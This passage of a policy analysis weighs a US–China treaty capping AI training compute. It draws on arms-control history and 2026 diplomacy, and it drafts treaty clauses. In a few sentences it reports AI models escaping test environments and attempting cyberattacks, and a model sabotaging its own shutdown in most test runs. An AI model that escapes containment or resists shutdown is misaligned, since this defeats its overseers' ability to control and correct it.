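The Washington Naval Treaty is a partial counterexample, because Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States or Britain. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, judged that Japan could not win a building race against American industry. In return, the Americans and British promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. Japan had by then accepted the smaller fleet for about fourteen years, which would be a long time in AI.

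Throttling would presumably mean cutting China off from chips and rented compute, which would lower what China expects to get without a deal. In the calculation, if China's estimate of its own chances fell from 40% to 20%, the two sides' demands would add up to 100 even if neither side feared disaster. But effective throttling also improves America's chances, so Washington may prefer to keep it. China would need to believe that the United States would lift the restrictions in exchange for a deal.

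The threat to withhold chips may also lose force over time as Chinese buyers turn to domestic ones. Chinese commentators expect further American curbs to push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 because China was developing competing chips.

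### Would China cheat?

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington-area think tank, and the physicist Michael Hochberg oppose any such deal. They argue that China wants arms control for AI partly because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not. They also argue that China gains whenever everybody else slows down, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. Trump made a similar point in September: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot".

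Dodge and Hochberg support their case with the Soviet record and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish. They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. They think no inspector or ceiling can control computing time, model weights or engineering talent. They would rather the United States act alone to deny China chips, software and cloud access, and develop AI as fast as possible.

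The Soviet record is more mixed than this suggests, and the Soviets cheated most where they could best hide it. They ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. They also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but American satellites found it in 1983, and the Soviets later admitted the violation and tore the radar down. Satellites could count missile silos, and the Soviets largely kept to the ceilings on those.

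On that reading, the risk from China depends on how strict the cap is. A training run could break the strictest proposed caps with only a few dozen chips, which would be easy to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be much harder to hide. Dodge and Hochberg are right that verification can't easily fix one difference between the two countries. Inspectors would rely partly on insiders to report secret projects, and an engineer in California can go to a newspaper at far less risk than one in Shanghai.

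To show that nobody could enforce a treaty, they list the ways restricted chips and American AI services already reach Chinese users. Their alternative, denying China those chips and services, would require closing the same leaks without China's help.

### Fear as a common interest

The main reason to expect that rivals might accept a limit anyway is that they share a danger. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier AI development. Salib and Goldstein connect these calls to incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

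AI companies are unusual in asking for a slowdown in their own product. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, explains that a company may lose customers if it delays a model or spends more on safety and its competitors don't. He adds that a country faces the same problem with its rivals. So each company has a reason to want a rule that binds all of them, rather than slow down alone. A general slowdown would also protect whoever is ahead when it starts, which gives competitors and China grounds for suspicion.

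Fear of AI can also be an argument against a treaty. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies believe that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify a speed limit, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, so it should tighten controls on chips. Dodge and Hochberg also take the danger seriously but reject a treaty. They cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow shutdown.

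Both governments have shown more concern about accidents. Neither wants an AI error to start a war or criminals to get powerful hacking tools. Their talks in 2026 have focused on these risks, which they can reduce without slowing development.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. The next round is planned for November, according to *Urgent* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue",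 after Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump said at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against "illusions about the differences" between them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

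Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the United States had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

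The dialogue due by November was set for the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place that day or what it produced. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding on military decisions would work.

War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on security policy, classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand and communicate with each other so that a mistake is less likely to lead to war. The dialogue and the incident channel do not restrict what either country may build, change the balance between them, or provide for verification or enforcement. The Shenzhen understanding is an oral promise about how armed forces use AI, and it sets no numerical limits. It extends a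 2024 agreement between the two countries to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

The superpowers used such measures throughout the Cold War. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. The weakness of these measures is that a state can easily stop taking part, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness.

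The next steps under discussion are of the same kind. Reddy thinks incident reporting and crisis communication are the most feasible. He also suggests common methods for testing models, and identity checks on customers who want the most powerful hacking tools. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December and are expected to discuss AI regulation, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), which cites a South China Morning Post report.

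## Which lessons of arms treaties still hold for compute?

If Washington and Beijing ever move from voluntary steps to a binding limit on compute, their negotiators can draw on a century of arms treaties. Most lessons from those treaties still apply once adapted to compute, but three familiar ones would be misleading.

### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

In 2023, Baker made the most detailed comparison of nuclear and AI verification, mostly while working as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. Baker reviewed three families of nuclear agreements and asked how often cheating had gone undetected.

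| Family | How states check it | Record of the strongest system | Record of weaker systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA inspections | Found undeclared work in Iran, the one known attempt | Missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| American limits with the Soviet Union and Russia | Satellites, and from 1987 also data exchanges and inspections | One accusation of serious secret cheating, over a Russian missile | Several disputed accusations |
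| Nuclear test bans | Sensors that pick up shock waves and airborne particles | Detected all six known North Korean tests | A possible test in 1979 that nobody has confirmed |

Baker concludes that the strongest widely used verification system in each family has had no known major failure. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons after promising under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to, and none got a bomb while still a member, though North Korea got one after it left. No state is known to have taken a bomb's worth of material from a plant under the IAEA's standard inspections. The states that cheated mostly built secret facilities instead.

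These systems have faced few real tests, though. The IAEA's strongest powers date from the late 1990s, and Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while they applied. In its report for 2021, the agency was still checking for secret activities in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted those powers. The United States accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles about five years after Russia began developing the banned missile. Baker tentatively calls American monitoring adequate, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. A five-year delay may matter more for AI, since ChatGPT has existed for less time than that.

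Baker's conclusion about AI covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors would check through features built into the chips. Governments and companies would object to such checks on grounds of secrecy, cost and missing legal powers. Baker argues that preparation could reduce each of these difficulties to one that some nuclear treaty has already managed. Two preparations matter most:

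- methods for checking chips that protect secrets, resist tampering and cost an acceptable amount;
- a first, incomplete inspection system whose powers governments can extend quickly once they want to.

This argument takes the difficulties one at a time, but no nuclear system faced all of them together. The Americans and Soviets let each other into missile bases, but those belonged to their armed forces. West Germany and Japan opened commercial plants to the IAEA, but they had given up nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers admit the agency only to civilian plants that they offer. A compute treaty would require the United States and China to open their most valuable companies to a kind of inspection that mainly states without nuclear weapons have accepted.

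Baker acknowledges other differences. Nuclear inspectors never had to verify what a computer was doing, and governments had seen what a nuclear bomb could do before they negotiated.

### Starting with the largest sites

The IAEA's first inspection system covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s it grew to cover all the nuclear facilities that states declared, and in the 1990s many states let the agency look for undeclared ones. Early on, governments would have regarded unannounced inspections as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. The superpowers also moved gradually, accepting inspections of intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and of long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher, in 1991.

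A narrow start suits compute too, but the IAEA took more than thirty years to widen its system, and AI hardware and methods change too fast for a compute treaty to expand that slowly. The treaty would need to start with the largest clusters and include a timetable for adding smaller ones.

The compute limit determines the cluster size at which inspections would start. At a third of its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 10²² FLOP in a year, so completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 9,500 H100s. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for at most about 2,100 clusters of that size. The true number was surely much lower, because single sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, so an agency of similar size could inspect them all. Money would not be the obstacle, since the IAEA's verification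 budget for 2022 was about $150 million, roughly 0.02% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

Other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers also eased the first steps by offering their own commercial plants for inspection. The United States could likewise offer a few data centres for inspection before asking China for access.

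### Searching where nobody has declared anything

Iraq nearly built a bomb while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Baker collected four explanations for why the negotiators had left this gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most countries could not build a complete nuclear industry in secret. They also thought that governments would refuse wider access and that the IAEA had no good way to search.

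After 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that its existing agreements let it take environmental samples, which it had not been doing. It also negotiated the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state signs separately. The protocol lets inspectors visit nearly any place in the country at a day's notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, but they still need to be told where to look. Baker found four states where the agency had investigated secret nuclear facilities. In three of them it acted mainly on tips from intelligence services, and in Iraq it had special powers that followed the country's military defeat.

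Hidden compute is harder to find than hidden nuclear work because it leaves no residue for inspectors to swab, and a server room can sit inside an ordinary office block. Inspectors would have to rely more on sales records, electricity bills and employees who report what they have seen. But 100,000 H100s fill about 12,500 servers, which nobody could remove discreetly in a day. A day's notice is therefore short enough to find hidden chips, though far too long to find out what they were computing, because an operator can delete software in minutes.

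A treaty capping compute should include the right to visit undeclared sites from the start. The IAEA had to ask states for that right later, and many never agreed.

### Exchanging data, and a place to argue about it

Treaties require states to report what they have, partly because false reports can expose violations. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged had very likely been a reactor. In North Korea, the first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

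Lying about compute could be harder because the data would come from private companies. A chip passes from its maker to a shipper and then to an owner, who needs electricity to run it. Each keeps records, and a government that wanted to hide a cluster would have to make those records consistent. But because owners replace chips quickly, a yearly exchange of lists would always be out of date, and makers would have to report sales automatically. The parties would also need to agree on how to count operations in each number format, and on what makes a group of chips one cluster.

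Data exchanges lead to disputes, so arms treaties usually set up a commission to settle them. The United States and the Soviet Union created one with SALT I. In the 1970s the Americans used it to ask about new Soviet silos, which turned out to be for launch control. The Soviets later complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

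*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes how the later commissions worked. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, diplomats, officers and technical experts met in confidence several times a year and decided by consensus. New START had a similar commission, but when the United States formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty in January 2023, the two sides had not met there since October 2021. Because decisions require consensus, either side can block them by staying away.

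A compute commission would need to meet more often than arms treaty commissions do, because a training run can finish within days, and it would need rules that work when a member is absent. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a rule. If one member demands an inspection of another's territory, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes within twelve hours to stop it. But no member has ever demanded one, and the United States and China might not want to submit to a council's vote.

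### Changing technical rules without a new treaty

The IAEA could adopt new inspection equipment by majority vote, but each state had to ratify any change that widened the scope of inspections. Baker notes that the ratified changes took years longer and still apply in fewer places.

Requiring consensus can also block technical updates. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the group's control lists.

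After the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, members of the chemical treaty added the Novichok family of nerve agents to its controlled list. Even under the treaty's simplified procedure for technical changes, the addition did not take effect until June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a compute cap would become about twelve times as permissive in that time.

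The cap on compute should fall automatically unless the commission votes to stop it. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a better precedent than any arms agreement. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all members. Legislatures may refuse to give outsiders such power over their countries' most valuable companies. As a compromise, they could ratify a range in advance and let the commission choose a figure within it.

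### How much checking is enough?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley uses this dispute to show that neither number came from a scientist. Instruments of the time could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government had decided how much doubt it could accept. The treaty the two countries signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

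Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and digging. Opponents assumed that cheating would be easy, and supporters assumed it would be hard.

The United States has also accepted weaker verification. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on American and Russian warheads had no verification provisions of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify compliance once START I expired, but thought Russia would probably comply anyway because it could not afford a larger arsenal. The United States ratified the treaty. Eight years later, New START provided for exchanges of missile test data. Its chief American negotiator considered them unnecessary for checking compliance and said some senators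 had insisted on them.

A compute treaty would need the same kind of political decision about the smallest violation that matters, and more would depend on the number chosen. With random sampling, inspectors would examine about 4,600 chips a year if the threshold is 10,000 chips, and about 1.4 million if it is 32. Opponents could try to block the treaty by insisting on a 32-chip threshold and calling it a technical requirement.

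Daley suggests that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their positions become fixed. Scientists from many countries did this for the nuclear test ban, developing and trying out detection methods for two decades before governments agreed on the treaty. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

### Three lessons that fail

SALT I relied entirely on satellites and other monitoring that each country did itself, after the Soviets had rejected inspections. Satellites can find large data centres by their size, cooling equipment and power lines. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A cluster of 9,500 draws about 13 megawatts, as much as an ordinary factory, and 32 chips need only 45 kilowatts. Satellite images also can't show what any of these chips are computing.

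The Washington Naval Treaty kept its limit on battleships at 35,000 tons each from 1922 until it expired in 1936. A fixed compute cap would not hold AI progress at the same level for even a year or two, because of efficiency gains.

Many politicians expect a fair treaty to set equal limits for both sides. After SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, Congress asked the president not to accept such an inequality in a later treaty, and SALT II set equal totals. An equal cap on compute would affect the two countries very differently. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. A cap of 2 million each would shut down about six sevenths of American capacity, while a cap of 14 million each would stop American growth and let China expand sevenfold. Even with equal numbers of chips, the side with better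 methods would get more out of them.

### Are Baker's conditions met?

The methods for checking chips aren't ready, because most are still designs or small-scale tests. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a public letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

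Even a first, incomplete inspection system doesn't exist, though parts of one do. American rules now require some exporters to report on foreign data centres, and the European Union requires developers to give notice of large training runs. Governments are also getting used to intervening. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. But each of these powers belongs to one government or bloc, and none lets American inspectors into Chinese data centres or Chinese inspectors into American ones. China also sees American export rules as a weapon against it, which makes them a poor foundation for a joint system.

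Governments could meet the second condition sooner, because a register of large clusters and a few voluntary visits need no new technology. Baker's study covers only verification, not whether governments will want to take these steps.

### Should governments limit something else?

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to fail in the dead zone, and advise governments to limit behaviour instead of capability. A 2022 CNAS report similarly distinguishes treaties that limit how many weapons a country has in peacetime from agreements that restrict how it uses them in war. It adds that states sometimes restrain themselves without an explicit agreement. Péczeli (2024) also thinks that arms control should manage competition in emerging technologies, not limit their development.

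The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is easy to observe, and let states keep making them. Italy used gas in Ethiopia ten years later, but the main powers did not use it on European battlefields in the Second World War.

A rule on behaviour suits dangers from military use of AI, such as a system that launches weapons on its own. It does little about the dangers that lead people to propose compute caps: an AI system that escapes its developer's control before anybody has decided to use it, or a criminal who downloads a model.

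A 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers proposes modeling AI governance on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for air travel, and the US Food and Drug Administration. It argues that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, there is no natural level at which to cap compute. It allows that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage.

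Airlines follow common standards because they need to land in other countries. A laboratory doesn't need its rivals' consent to train a larger model, so standards alone would not hold it back. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, but only because one government gives it that power. Standards bodies would still be useful to a treaty, because somebody has to define how to count FLOP and how to test a model.

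In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argue that governments need not wait for better technology. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips are doing. AI systems could help them search the records.

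Such inspectors could enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips. Choussat and Khoja suggest restricting AI systems that do AI research on their own and limiting how long they may work without a person. Inspectors could also test a model before and after post-training and block it if its general abilities had risen too much, while still allowing work that makes it safer. This addresses the problem that compute is only loosely linked to danger, because inspectors would see the methods as well as the hardware.

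Choussat and Khoja answer the objection that inspections would expose trade secrets by saying that these secrets already leak through publications, spying and staff who change jobs. They compare the plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. But the hosts of those inspections covered the warheads to hide their design, while the proposed inspectors would see the most valuable designs in the building. The leading country would give up much of any advantage its methods provide. Its rival would also learn how to train strong models with less compute, which would make a small hidden cluster more useful.

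The other difficulty is finding hidden clusters. An inspector inside a declared company can't see a secret project elsewhere, which is how Iraq escaped detection. Choussat and Khoja would look for such projects by comparing the chips manufacturers have sold with those companies declare, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. But the number of smuggled chips is so uncertain that the comparison would start with a large gap. If one country refused inspection, they think the other could slow it down with export controls or by sabotaging its training runs. But sabotage might start the conflict the treaty was meant to prevent.

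The plan needs less new technology than any other, but it requires more trust or more fear. It could work as an emergency measure after a serious accident, while engineers finish the less intrusive tools.

### Rewriting "no party shall exceed N chips"

The simplest compute treaty modelled on an arms ceiling would limit each party to N chips. Each of the five clauses below revises that limit to account for one way compute differs from weapons.

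*1. Each party shall prevent any training run above the limit. It may otherwise own and use as many chips as it likes.*

Because most chips do ordinary commercial work, this clause limits training runs and drops N, so advertisers, banks and cloud companies can keep using theirs. But a country with seven times as many chips as its rival keeps its advantage in running models and in small experiments. A government that mainly wants to limit that advantage would want to restore N, and the two sides would then have to agree on its size.

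*2. Each party shall have the legal power to stop a run on its territory, whoever owns or rents the chips. The owner's home state shall report the same chips.*

This clause addresses private ownership by placing the duty on the government that can send in the police, and the two reports can be checked against each other. Countries like Thailand would have to pass new laws before joining. The clause does not cover data centres in countries that stay out, and it leaves inspectors to negotiate over cloud customers' secrets.

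*3. Any cluster that could reach the limit within a year shall keep records that inspectors can test, or have outside connections too slow for large training runs, or stay switched off.*

Operators who need flexible chips can choose to keep records, and those who only serve customers can choose slow connections. Limits on connection speed could come first, since the record-keeping technology isn't ready. Developers might still spread one training run over many small clusters. Inspectors would also need a way to exempt scientific work that depends on fast connections without letting developers use the exemption to hide training.

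*4. Manufacturers shall register every AI chip before delivery. The commission's staff shall rate each new model in H100-equivalents before it goes on sale.*

This clause keeps the register current as owners replace their hardware. Owners would also have to account for retired chips. Baker suggests that inspectors could watch facilities destroy old chips, or owners could store them until they are obsolete. The register would miss smuggled chips and any others that owners failed to declare at the start. A single rating also hides improvements in memory and connections.

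*5. The limit starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, counts every stage of training, and falls by two thirds each year unless the commission votes for a different rate.*

The falling limit follows the slowest of the main estimates of algorithmic progress and brings smaller clusters under clause 3 every year. The last column of the table assumes that the world keeps the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 and divides them into clusters of the smallest size that inspectors must cover, which is the worst case for that stock.

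| Years after the start | Limit (FLOP) | Smallest cluster covered (H100s) | Largest possible number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 9,500 | 2,100 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 6,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 350 | 57,000 |

The real numbers would be lower, because large companies would keep most of their chips together. But the stock has grown considerably since 2025, and if methods improve faster than threefold a year, the limit would have to fall faster and cover even smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues would avoid this gradual widening by monitoring every cluster of more than sixteen H100s from the beginning, and they would also restrict research into better methods. Governments would find these terms much harder to accept at the start.

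The commission would have to set the rate without a reliable measure of algorithmic progress, since estimates of it differ by a factor of twenty. The fifth clause also leaves out the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, which can partly replace training, and it can't restrict models whose weights are already public.
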